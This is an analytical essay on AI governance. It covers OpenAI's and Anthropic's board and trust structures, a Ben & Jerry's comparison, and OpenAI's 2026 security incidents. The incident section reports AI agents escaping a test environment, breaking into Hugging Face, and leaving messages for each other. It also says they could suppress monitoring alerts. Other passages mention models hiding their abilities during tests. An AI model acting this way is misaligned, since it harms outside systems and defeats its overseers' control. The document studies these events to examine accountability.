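On 9 September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the Safety and Security Committee. The Foundation's directors had the formal power to appoint him. Taylor, who chairs both boards, said that Christiano's technical judgement and his government work on AI safety would strengthen their oversight.

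His expertise is closely related to the job. From 2017 to 2021, he led OpenAI's research on *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people want. He helped develop a training method in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and became a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests advanced models. Because OpenAI had employed him, it could also judge his work from experience.

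In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He thinks AI systems may soon do AI research themselves, which could speed up progress so much that developers have little time to solve alignment. He also fears that training agents to maximize reward could teach them to seek power and hide what they are doing. He puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and stresses that these are personal beliefs, not the results of a model.

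Given the loyalty-competence trade-off, we would expect a nervous leader to avoid an able critic like this, so the appointment is some evidence against the idea that OpenAI wants only compliant directors. The evidence is fairly weak because appointing him took little power from the other directors. If nobody else has left since February 2026, he has one of eleven votes on the Foundation's board.

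The Foundation also faced a late October 2026 deadline to have a second director who did not serve on the company's board, and critics had just complained that it still had only Kolter. Christiano seems to meet Delaware's version of this requirement, but California's refers to a "current" director, which could mean someone who was already on the board in October 2025. The critics do not seem to read it that way, since their summary leaves out the word "current".

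Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano would join both the Foundation's board and the company's, but according to the Foundation's announcement, he will be only a non-voting observer on the company's board. The advantage is that he will not have to review decisions he helped make as a company director. But he cannot vote when that board decides how much to spend on safety or whether to keep the chief executive. His observer seat is also less secure than Kolter's, because the California agreement guarantees one only to the committee's chairman.

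On the committee, Christiano does have a vote, though its value depends on how the others use his advice. Suppose five members decide by majority, he is right 80% of the time, each of the other four is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The committee would then be right 75.2% of the time, compared with 68.3% if the fifth member were like the other four and 80% if Christiano decided alone. The committee would be right more often if the others deferred to him on technical questions, and they could still disagree with him on matters he understands less well.

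The appointment also deprives the government of Christiano's help with evaluating any developer's models. He has agreed that in his government post he will take no part in matters concerning OpenAI or in any evaluation of AI models. This prevents him from testing OpenAI's or its competitors' models for the public while he sits on OpenAI's board. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) mentions a broader criticism that AI companies hire senior officials to influence regulation. The recusal answers only part of this criticism, because an official's former colleagues may still respect his opinion of a company.

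Christiano writes that joining OpenAI does not mean he endorses its safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour and results they can verify.

### Comparing the boards of 2023 and 2026

Two months before Christiano joined, OpenAI had added two bankers to both boards: David Vélez, who runs the Brazilian digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the American bank BNY. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) links their appointment to a possible stock-market listing in 2027. Vince would chair the audit committee, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*.

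The table groups the directors by their main experience. The 2026 column combines Weiss's list of the board in February with the later appointments.

| Main experience | Nonprofit board, November 2023 | Foundation board, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI research or policy | Sutskever, Toner | Kolter, Christiano |
| Technology companies | Altman, Brockman, D'Angelo, McCauley | Altman, D'Angelo, Taylor |
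| Banking and investment | None | Ogunlesi, Vélez, Vince |
| Law, the military and large charities | None | Seligman, Nakasone, Desmond-Hellmann |

Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that the directors who arrived after Altman's return lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. That concern is less persuasive for the Foundation's board now that Kolter and Christiano have joined it. Neither researcher works for the company as of 2026, whereas the board's leading technical expert in 2023, Sutskever, was an employee who reported to Altman. But Kolter and Christiano are also the only two Foundation directors who cannot vote on the company's board.

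How much this matters depends on the risk. Weiss distinguishes technical skill, which is understanding how a system works, from policy skill, which is understanding what it may do to society. If an AI system controlled nuclear missiles, anyone could see that losing control of it would be disastrous, and the hard part would be judging how likely that was. A program that picks songs may be easy to understand, but it takes policy skill to see whether it narrows people's view of other cultures. A former general may be better than a machine-learning professor at judging how an enemy would use a model, but worse at judging whether the model has learned to cheat on its tests.

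The newer directors' business experience may also bring conflicts of interest. Vélez and Vince run companies that are OpenAI customers, and Taylor co-founded an AI company, Sierra. Taylor has said he will step aside from OpenAI decisions when the two companies' interests overlap. OpenAI's board decides which of its members count as independent, as Meta's does.

None of this experience proves good judgement. The 2023 directors may have judged Altman correctly, since senior colleagues later described similar problems under oath, but they badly misjudged how Microsoft and the staff would react. A board with more bankers and executives might have secured Microsoft's support first, or might never have voted to dismiss him. Any director who considers dismissing him now knows that three of the four who voted to do so in 2023 were off the board within a week.

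## Guardians who choose their own successors: Ben and Jerry's and Anthropic

The board of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's was also meant to guard its company's mission. Two years before OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, it fought the company's owner, the consumer-goods group Unilever, and lost. Anthropic, whose founders had all worked at OpenAI, chose its own mission guardians in 2023 and also gave its stockholders a way to remove them.

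### A board that the owner could not dismiss

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded their company in Vermont in 1978 and tried to combine profits with good works. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to leave some decisions to an independent board. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), describes how the contracts divided power. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. The board looked after the company's social mission and charitable giving. It could also block any use of the trademark that a majority of its members reasonably thought would damage the brand's integrity.

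Unilever filled two of the eleven board seats. The other nine directors elected their own colleagues and successors, and only a majority of the nine could have one of them removed. They had no similar power over the staff, who all reported to the Ben & Jerry's chief executive, whom Unilever appointed.

For two decades, the directors and Unilever kept their quarrels private. In 2008, the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The directors objected that this would devastate the local economy and, by their own account, Unilever gave way. The directors sometimes considered suing Unilever but did not do so until 2022.

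### The Israeli licence

The Israeli businessman Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream under licence since the late 1980s. He sold it in Israel and in territory beyond its 1967 borders. From about 2014, activists pressed the board to stop sales beyond those borders, and in July 2020 the board told managers to plan for this. Zinger could not easily stop selling only in those areas, because Israeli law forbids companies to discriminate between customers by location.

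On 19 July 2021, against Unilever's wishes, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. According to the announcement, the ice cream would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive had that sentence added without the board's agreement, and the directors told NBC News that it did not reflect their position.

At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell their Unilever investments, and Zinger sued. In June 2022, Unilever settled by transferring to him everything he needed to run the business in Israel and the disputed territory, including the rights to the Hebrew brand name. His contract as a licensee had six months left, but the settlement let him sell the ice cream indefinitely.

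The directors sued Unilever, and the two sides settled that December. Unilever promised $5 million to human-rights and humanitarian groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose with Unilever's consent. It also promised to buy almonds from a Palestinian collective, and later set the amount at $2 million a year for at least ten years. Unilever rejected the groups Mittal chose. An arbitrator found the first refusal reasonable, and the board sued again after a second.

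In 2025, Unilever moved its ice-cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, which changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws. A new nine-year limit on directors' service counted the years they had already served, so Mittal and two others had to leave. The rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the two company appointees. In early 2026, the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes. If Magnum wins, it will have removed a self-perpetuating board by rewriting the rules about who could sit on it.

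### How guardians can do too much

Critics of mission guardians usually expect them to do too little, because a company needs investors, partners and staff, most of whom want it to make money, and its guardians may give in. Fried and Reiter accept this, but argue that guardians may also do too much. A mission such as benefiting humanity is too vague for a contract to reward guardians for achieving it, and nobody outside the board can dismiss them for failing. Guardians may therefore harm investors and their own mission at once, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

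Suppose that a boycott would advance the mission by 10 if it worked. If it failed, the owner would take the decision away from the guardians permanently, which would set the mission back by 20. With a 30% chance of success, the expected result for the mission is

0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 20 = −11.

A guardian who cared only about the mission would not try the boycott. But if she also values taking a public stand at 15, whether or not the boycott works, it is worth 4 to her. She might also overestimate the odds. If she thinks the chance of success is 80%, she expects the mission to gain 4 (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20). The harm to the mission is a conflict cost in the first case and a competence cost in the second. In both cases she leaves the investors' losses out of her calculation.

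Fried and Reiter suggest two possible explanations for what happened at Ben & Jerry's. The directors may not have understood the limits of their power, or they may have cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding. Their second example is OpenAI's dismissal of Altman in 2023. He returned within days, and some of the company's most safety-minded researchers eventually left to found competitors.

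### What two failures can show

Fried and Reiter found only three companies where guardians could overrule outside investors to protect a mission that conflicts sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Many other companies belong to foundations or trusts but don't face the same conflict. The trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey pays for a school, so it wants Hershey to make money. The foundation that controls the drug company Novo Nordisk also depends on the company's profits to support medical research. Patagonia and Bosch have mission-minded owners but no outside investors.

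Investors could not dismiss the guardians at Ben & Jerry's or OpenAI, and both arrangements broke down, but two cases are a very small sample. If such guardians caused a disaster at only half of the companies that had them, there would still be a one in four chance of seeing disasters at both of these companies. Ben & Jerry's board lasted 21 years before the boycott, and OpenAI had combined guardians with investors for about four years before the dismissal. Two breakdowns in a combined 25 years may be a bad record, but there is no comparison group of similar companies run by founders or investors.

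The damage at Ben & Jerry's is also harder to measure than Fried and Reiter's summary suggests. Unilever's shares lost almost $10 billion around the time of the boycott, but the company published disappointing results in the same week. Its chief executive announced his retirement in 2022, after a failed attempt to buy part of the drug company GSK had also angered investors. Unilever promised at least $25 million to causes the guardians favoured, so they did not lose everything, though they later accused the company of breaking those promises.

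Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper, but he doesn't say which dispute or which side called him. The main events are public record, so his role matters more for the paper's judgements about motive than for its account of events. Some of those judgements rely on claims in Unilever's court filings, such as the claim that Mittal became "recklessly" focused on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

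Other scholars fear the opposite error. A 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, which Fried and Reiter cite, concludes that a drift towards profit may be inevitable at AI companies, partly because employees who own shares care about the share price. Fried and Reiter expect OpenAI's current directors to avoid another confrontation in the short run, and think those directors may be tempted to put profit first. Fried told *Fortune* (2026) that he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change their 2025 agreement.

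The same guardians could make both errors, giving way for twenty years and then overreaching once. But this makes the theory hard to disprove, because a board that has caused no trouble may still cause some later. The two failures are better evidence for the narrower point that both boards had the formal power to make their decision but needed people they did not control to carry it out.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

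Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, like OpenAI's business. Its guardians are the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic describes them as five people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, barred by the rules from any financial interest in the company. Anthropic chose the first trustees. Since then, the trustees have chosen their successors after consulting the company, so the trust is self-perpetuating, like Ben & Jerry's board. Trustees serve one-year terms, which presumably lets the others choose not to reappoint a colleague instead of dismissing her.

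The trustees' main power is to elect and remove a majority of the company's directors, four out of seven in 2026. They do not run the company or, so far, sit on its board. The directors must weigh investors' profits, the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects, but they can decide how much weight each deserves. OpenAI's directors have less freedom, since on questions of safety they may consider only the mission.

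The trust began with one of five board seats and was to get a third seat, and so a majority, by May 2027, or earlier if Anthropic raised $6 billion. Soon after the crisis at OpenAI in 2023, TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reported that Anthropic had raised $7 billion, though investors may not have paid all of it yet. But Anthropic did not announce a majority of trust-appointed directors until April 2026, as the business-ethics professor Kingston notes. The trust may have had the formal right to a majority well before it used that right.

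The prospectus that Anthropic published in October 2026 for its stock-market listing describes a second centre of power. The seven founders will jointly own Founder LLC, which will hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Anthropic told investors that no public company had a directly comparable structure, and that issuing new shares would not dilute the founders' votes, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

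| Share class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain special matters only | No |
| N | Business partners, including Google and Amazon | None, with a few legal exceptions | Yes |

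Each remaining founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and the majority decides, so any four of the seven can decide a general vote of shareholders. The other founders can therefore outvote the chief executive, Dario Amodei, whereas nobody can outvote Zuckerberg at Meta. According to Financial Express, the founders also have nearly equal stakes of 241 to 246 million Class A shares each, counting some options and similar rights. But the seven left OpenAI together and have worked closely ever since, so they may be less independent of each other than strangers would be.

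Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company. Anthropic has used the resulting exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee, which would otherwise have to consist of independent directors. She is the company's president, chairs its board and is Dario Amodei's sister. Her place on the committee matters less because the trust itself chooses most of the directors.

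KSL reports that the board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Unlike Meta's committees, it can focus on safety and risk because it doesn't also have to check the accounts. How far it can protect the public depends on whether it can stop a release, as OpenAI's committee can.

The founders' special votes will eventually end. Once most of the founders have left and the Class F share no longer exists, the directors will switch to staggered three-year terms, as Meta's will if its Class B shares lose their majority of the votes. Anthropic has also planned for the trust's share falling into the hands of someone with no commitment to its mission. In that case, its directors would still have to follow the rules about its public purpose.

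In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the commentator thezvi concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic for now and that the trust will take over when enough of them have left. He expects that to happen well after the date by which Anthropic thinks AI will have changed the world beyond recognition. If he is right, the trust will have the most power only after the company has made many of its most dangerous decisions.

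### Who could replace the chief executive?

The prospectus gives the trustees no direct power to dismiss Dario Amodei, according to NDTV Profit. They would have to act through the directors.

Suppose the trustees decide that Amodei has misled the board about a dangerous model. They can tell the four directors they elected what they think, but those directors must decide for themselves. If the other three directors support Amodei, all four must vote against him. If each has an independent 80% chance of doing so, the vote succeeds 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The majority may be even less secure, because thezvi reports complications with one of the trust's seats.

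If one director refuses, the trustees can remove him and elect someone who agrees with them. This is slower than a single vote, because the trustees have to persuade a board, or replace part of it, before they can dismiss anyone. Amodei could use the time to win support from investors and staff, but the trustees could also use it to discover that they are wrong.

The founders could not save him through an ordinary shareholder vote, because their 50.1% does not count in electing the trust's directors. They would need to overrule the trust. Thezvi says they can do this together with the employees, who will have special votes through their Class E shares. These votes are roughly proportional to the shares that employees have pledged to charity. OpenAI's employees put pressure on the board by threatening to resign. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat, and they would also have a formal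 vote.

Anthropic's leaders have long said that its structure is safer than OpenAI's. In TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, recalls assuring worried investors and clients in 2023 that OpenAI's crisis could not happen at Anthropic. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could imagine a similar crisis there.

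She seems to be right, at least about the formal rules. Four directors who agree can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, just as four could at OpenAI. The most important difference is that the chief executive's supporters may then be able to vote Anthropic's guardians out of power, whereas at OpenAI they had to make the board's position untenable.

### The power to overrule the trust

Anthropic gave its stockholders this kind of power from the start. If a large enough majority agreed, they could change the trust's arrangements without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to grow over time, so that the trust would become harder to overrule as the technology became more powerful. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who worked on the trust, calls this power a "failsafe" that protects stockholders. It also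 describes the trust as a modest experiment, and it makes sense to be able to end an experiment that goes wrong.

Fried and Reiter call the provision a "kill switch", because stockholders could use it to end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. They think it makes Anthropic much less likely to suffer a disaster like those at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. Trustees who know that investors can remove them should be more reluctant to start a conflict, and investors can dismiss them if they start one anyway. Fried and Reiter expect any other company that appoints guardians to copy the idea.

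But the trust also loses some of its independence, even if nobody ever uses the switch. Suppose investors would lose 5 by ending the trust, because of bad publicity and angry staff. They will put up with any decision that costs them less than 5 and overrule any that costs more. The trustees know this, so they will propose only decisions the investors would accept.

| Decision | Cost to investors | Benefit to the public | Would it survive? |
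|---|---|---|---|
| A short delay to fix a minor fault | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| A pointless boycott | 8 | 0 | No |
| Shelving a very dangerous model | 50 | 1,000 | No |

The switch prevents the pointless boycott, as Fried and Reiter intend. It also prevents the trust from shelving the dangerous model, because investors who care only about money ignore the benefit to the public and compare their loss of 50 with the 5 it would cost them to end the trust. Raising the required majority would let a minority of investors who cared about the danger protect the trust, but it would also make a reckless trust harder to remove.

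Some power to overrule the trust seems to survive the listing, but the people who can use it have changed. In May 2026, Fried and Reiter could still describe this power as a protection for investors. A few months later, Anthropic announced that the founders would hold most of the general votes. If those votes count towards the required majority, public investors, who have at most 49.9%, can never overrule the trust without the founders. Google and Amazon will have even less influence, because their Class N shares carry no general votes. In thezvi's reading, the founders and employees together hold the power to overrule the trust.

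That would make the switch a different kind of protection. Investors who can dismiss the trustees have a reason to do so when the trust costs them money. Founders and employees own shares, so they have that reason too, but they also run the company that the trust is supposed to check. If the trust acted against the chief executive because he had hidden a danger, his fellow founders and his staff would decide whether the trust kept its power.

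One argument for trusting them with the decision is that the founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times. A delay that reduced a founder's stake by $100 million would therefore eventually cost him only $20 million. Most employees with Class E votes have made similar pledges, so money may influence both groups less than it would ordinary investors. But they could still be biased in other ways. For example, a founder who has spent years on a model may sincerely believe that it is safe.

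### Whether outsiders know enough

Trustees with no financial stake should have low conflict costs, but Weiss warns that their competence costs may be higher than the founders'. How much this matters depends on the product. Weiss gives the examples of a missile-control system and a music-playlist program. The people who built the missile-control system are probably best placed to judge how likely an accident is, but an outsider who has studied culture may be a better judge of how the playlist program affects its listeners.

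Anthropic's founders are strong where Weiss expects insiders to be strong. Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI and helped develop ways of training AI with human feedback. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) describes Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, as a theoretical physicist who also works on machine learning.

The trust has moved in the other direction. Its first five trustees included Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's foundation in September 2026, and Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND. The other three ran charities, mostly in global health and development. By January 2026, only Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative remained. The other two trustees by then were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of California's supreme court, and Richard Fontaine, who runs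 a think tank on national security.

These are able people, but none of the three made a career in AI research. Thezvi calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its members seem well prepared for questions such as how a model might affect health care, courts or relations between countries. They may struggle with questions such as whether a model is hiding its real abilities during tests, unless they have their own experts to advise them.

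Trustees do not have to answer such questions themselves if they can choose directors who can, but the trust's choices suggest that it was looking for other skills. When it appointed Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in 2025, Shah praised his leadership, philanthropy and commitment to addressing AI's effects on society (Advanced Television, *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board*, 2025). Hastings had also served on the boards of Facebook and Microsoft, so he should understand how large technology companies work and how their managers present bad news.

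Narasimhan's experience may be more useful than it first appears. A drug company has to judge from trials its own staff designed whether a product is safe enough to sell. He will know that a badly designed test can produce a good result. However, an AI model might change its behaviour to pass a test, which the human body doesn't do in a drug trial.

The evidence fits Weiss's claim fairly well. The people at Anthropic with the least money at stake know less about the technology than those with the most. This does not prove that the trustees would make worse decisions, because nobody has published a case in which the trust and the founders disagreed about a release.

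The trust could reduce its competence costs by appointing another researcher like Christiano. But many people with that knowledge have worked for an AI developer, own shares in one or hope to work for one later, so choosing them might bring back some of the conflict costs the trust was meant to avoid. Competitors may also want to hire a trustee who knows enough to challenge the founders, and one former trustee now sits on the board that controls OpenAI.

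## Who could stop the work and who answered for it: OpenAI's 2026 security incidents

Anthropic's trustees have not yet had a public dispute with its founders over a dangerous model. OpenAI's managers and directors faced a more public test in July 2026, when AI agents the company was evaluating escaped their test environment and got into outside systems, mainly those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. From late May onwards, people had to decide repeatedly whether to stop, continue or restart the work. Nearly all of them worked for OpenAI, so the case is a good test of how control by one developer works when a danger grows over several weeks.

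### Who decided what, from May to July

OpenAI gave dates for the main decisions in a technical report in August. It mentioned teams and did not name individuals.

| 2026 | Decision | Who decided | What they knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Work continued after the first signs of trouble | Not stated | An internal team had seen an agent use the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An evaluation continued after a security alert | On-call staff advised that it need not stop | The suspicious activity came from the evaluation |
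| 5 July | Staff took an internal system offline | Incident responders | Agents had gained administrator-level control of it |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations restarted | Not stated | Staff had repaired the weaknesses they knew about |
| 19–20 July | Staff stopped the evaluation | Incident responders | A new alert, then evidence of a link to Hugging Face |
| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible | Not stated | The early findings of the investigation |

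The advice of 27 June looks bad now, but the staff may have expected the evaluation to set off alarms because it tested hacking skill. Stopping it that day might also have changed little, because the attack on Hugging Face came from agents running after the restart on 7 July. The restart needs more explanation, because it came only two days after responders found that agents had taken control of an internal system. OpenAI does not say who approved it or whether anyone argued against it.

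The people in charge also lacked information that their staff had. On 27 June, responders noticed that agents were leaving messages for each other. According to OpenAI, more than a week later the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents still did not know about the messages or understand why they mattered. This resembles a hidden profile, except that the information was spread across a hierarchy rather than among people in a meeting.

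Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI received another internal alert on 19 July, and its responders began to stop the evaluation about five and a half hours later, six days after the attack had ended. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI confirmed its models' role roughly ten days after the break-in.

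### What the safety committee is known to have done

The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the attack on 21 July, it said the committee would oversee the review. The public does not know whether the committee was aware of the alerts in May and June or had any part in the restart. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* points out that the committee does not publish its decisions. The committee could therefore have objected in private.

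The committee may also never have had a chance to object. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a check on releases would not have applied to it. The committee's right to approve safety and security measures is broader and might have covered the evaluation, but the members could have used it only if someone had told them there was a decision to make.

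OpenAI kept pausing and restarting work after July. On 18 August, it announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, it announced a wider pause for its most capable models. Late that month, news came out that it had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The new agent had not stayed within the scope of its tasks, according to a headline in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

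The shelved release is the best evidence in this case that a company can stop itself, because OpenAI's own tests found the problem and a delay before a possible stock-market listing is expensive. But OpenAI presented the pauses and the shelved release as company decisions, which leaves it unclear who insisted on the delay. The episode supports concentrated control if the managers decided alone and distributed oversight if the committee forced them to, so either side can cite it.

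California alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. ITPro reports that OpenAI's admission came after the Hugging Face disclosure, so the public waited at least three weeks to hear about the incident. Neither outlet reports when OpenAI told the Australian government, who chose that date, or whether the safety committee knew. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* says that OpenAI and other developers often disclose incidents weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers have found them.

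### What it takes to hold someone to account

In Fearon's definition, an agent is accountable if his principal can reward or punish him. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, added a duty to explain. In his account, an official is accountable to a court or a parliament if he must explain and justify his conduct to that body, which can question him and pass judgement, and if he may face consequences. An official is therefore not accountable if he explains everything but risks nothing, or if he loses his job without a chance to explain.

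OpenAI explained a good deal, though slowly. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that two days after the disclosure, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. On 26 August, OpenAI published its 37-page report, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis. The two organisations had spoken to staff and received about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote.

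But OpenAI had asked the independent firms to examine only 7 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Before that week, the staff had advised letting the evaluation continue, and they discovered the attack after the week ended. The firms therefore learned a lot about the agents but much less about the staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's own report contains none of the employees' reasoning. Without that, nobody outside the company can tell whether the advice of 27 June was careless or a sensible judgement that turned out badly.

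The American political theorist Dennis Thompson described another obstacle in 1980, the *problem of many hands*. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say, even in principle, which of them is responsible for the result. At OpenAI, one team saw the signs in May, on-call staff gave the advice in June, responders made repairs in July, and someone let the evaluations restart. Each may have acted reasonably given what they knew. This weakens the argument that concentrated control makes it obvious who is responsible. OpenAI was clearly the organisation responsible for the attack, but it is hard to say which people within it were responsible.

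Bovens sets out several ways to deal with this. A court can hold the organisation responsible as if it were a person, which is simple but may leave the people who made the decisions unpunished. It can hold the person at the top responsible for everything, although that person may have known nothing about it. It can blame every member equally, which is usually unfair, or judge each person by their own contribution, which is fair but needs detailed records.

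Accountability can also affect how well people decide. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on this. People were most careful and self-critical when they knew before deciding that they would have to justify themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they could not guess and which cared more about how they decided than about the outcome. People who learned this only after making up their minds tended to defend their decision. In some experiments, those who expected to be judged by results were also more inclined to keep putting money into a failing project.

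These were mostly laboratory studies, and few participants had a costly evaluation to run. Still, they suggest that telling on-call staff in June that someone would read their reasons would have helped OpenAI more than asking for those reasons in August did.

### California's lawsuit

Fifteen US state attorneys general wrote to Altman in early August telling him to preserve every record of the attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened his own investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of misleading the public about how safely it tests models and of creating a public nuisance. He blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*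 (2026).

IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI itself reported the 80 known incidents Bonta cites. They are cases in which the company lost control of agents during testing, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on any of the claims. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the state seemed to be singling out one company for a problem that every major developer has found. This defence is an industry-wide version of the problem of many hands, and it does not answer the charge that OpenAI's staff missed warnings.

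The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists as defendants the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group and up to 100 others whom the state has not yet identified. It names no executive or director. In Bovens's terms, California is holding the organisation responsible, and it is suing both OpenAI Group and the Foundation that oversees it.

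The state asks for a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would pay

80 × $2,500 = $200,000,

which is about a millionth of what the Foundation's stake in the company was worth in September. A court could count differently, for example by treating every customer whom OpenAI misled as a separate violation. The other demands matter more. California wants OpenAI to hand over profits from the alleged misconduct, and it wants a judge to order the company to change its practices. An order of that kind would give an outsider direct power over how OpenAI tests its models, though only after the damage.

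The lawsuit may also make OpenAI and other developers less willing to disclose problems. Bonta uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including its report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Adams and Ferreira's strict board had the same difficulty, because a chief executive tells a board less when it is more likely to act on the information.

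OpenAI's conduct is consistent with this worry, though it could also be ordinary legal caution. In September, OpenAI promised to err on the side of disclosing incidents. But California alleges that the company answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). A law that punished companies more heavily for hiding an incident than for having one would reduce the problem.

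### Was one organisation easier to hold to account?

Having one developer in control made the response simpler in some ways. The attorneys general could send one letter to one chief executive. OpenAI's responders could shut down a whole family of models within days, without asking another company for permission. California did not have to work out how much anyone else was to blame.

Blame is harder to assign when several organisations share the work. ITPro has identified Irregular, an outside testing firm, as the source of "misconfigurations" that led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. In such a case, the developer can blame the tester for a bad setup, and the tester can blame the developer for not supervising its own model. Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности* reports that, a few days before California sued, the advocacy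 group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX together and demanded a pause in AI development. The nonprofits will have to deal with four companies whose staff knew different things at different times.

However, OpenAI, the company that was easy to blame, also held nearly all the evidence. It chose which week the outside researchers would study, and it decides what the public learns about its staff's reasoning. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did because it was monitoring its own systems and did not depend on OpenAI's alerts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) mentions that Anthropic and Meta also reported break-ins by their own models in the following weeks. OpenAI's disclosure had prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own tests, where it found three incidents and later a fourth.

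It is less certain that shared authority would have prevented the attack. If the restart on 7 July had needed the safety committee's signature, the members would probably have consulted the leaders of the incident response, who did not yet understand what the agents were doing. The committee's signature would then have added little. The committee would have helped more if it could have directly questioned the staff who were on call on 27 June.

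### Three questions about saying no

*Who Can Say No?* is an attempt to make such failures visible in advance. In it, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask every developer to answer three questions in public:

- Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

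Companies can easily answer such questions with statements of good intentions. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore accept an answer only if it includes a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a way to stop the work that somebody has used or tested. A company that has never stopped anything may say so instead. They are more interested in how many decisions changed after someone objected than in the number of stops, which they don't treat as a score because frequent stops may mean that the supervisors are alert or that the earlier work is poor.

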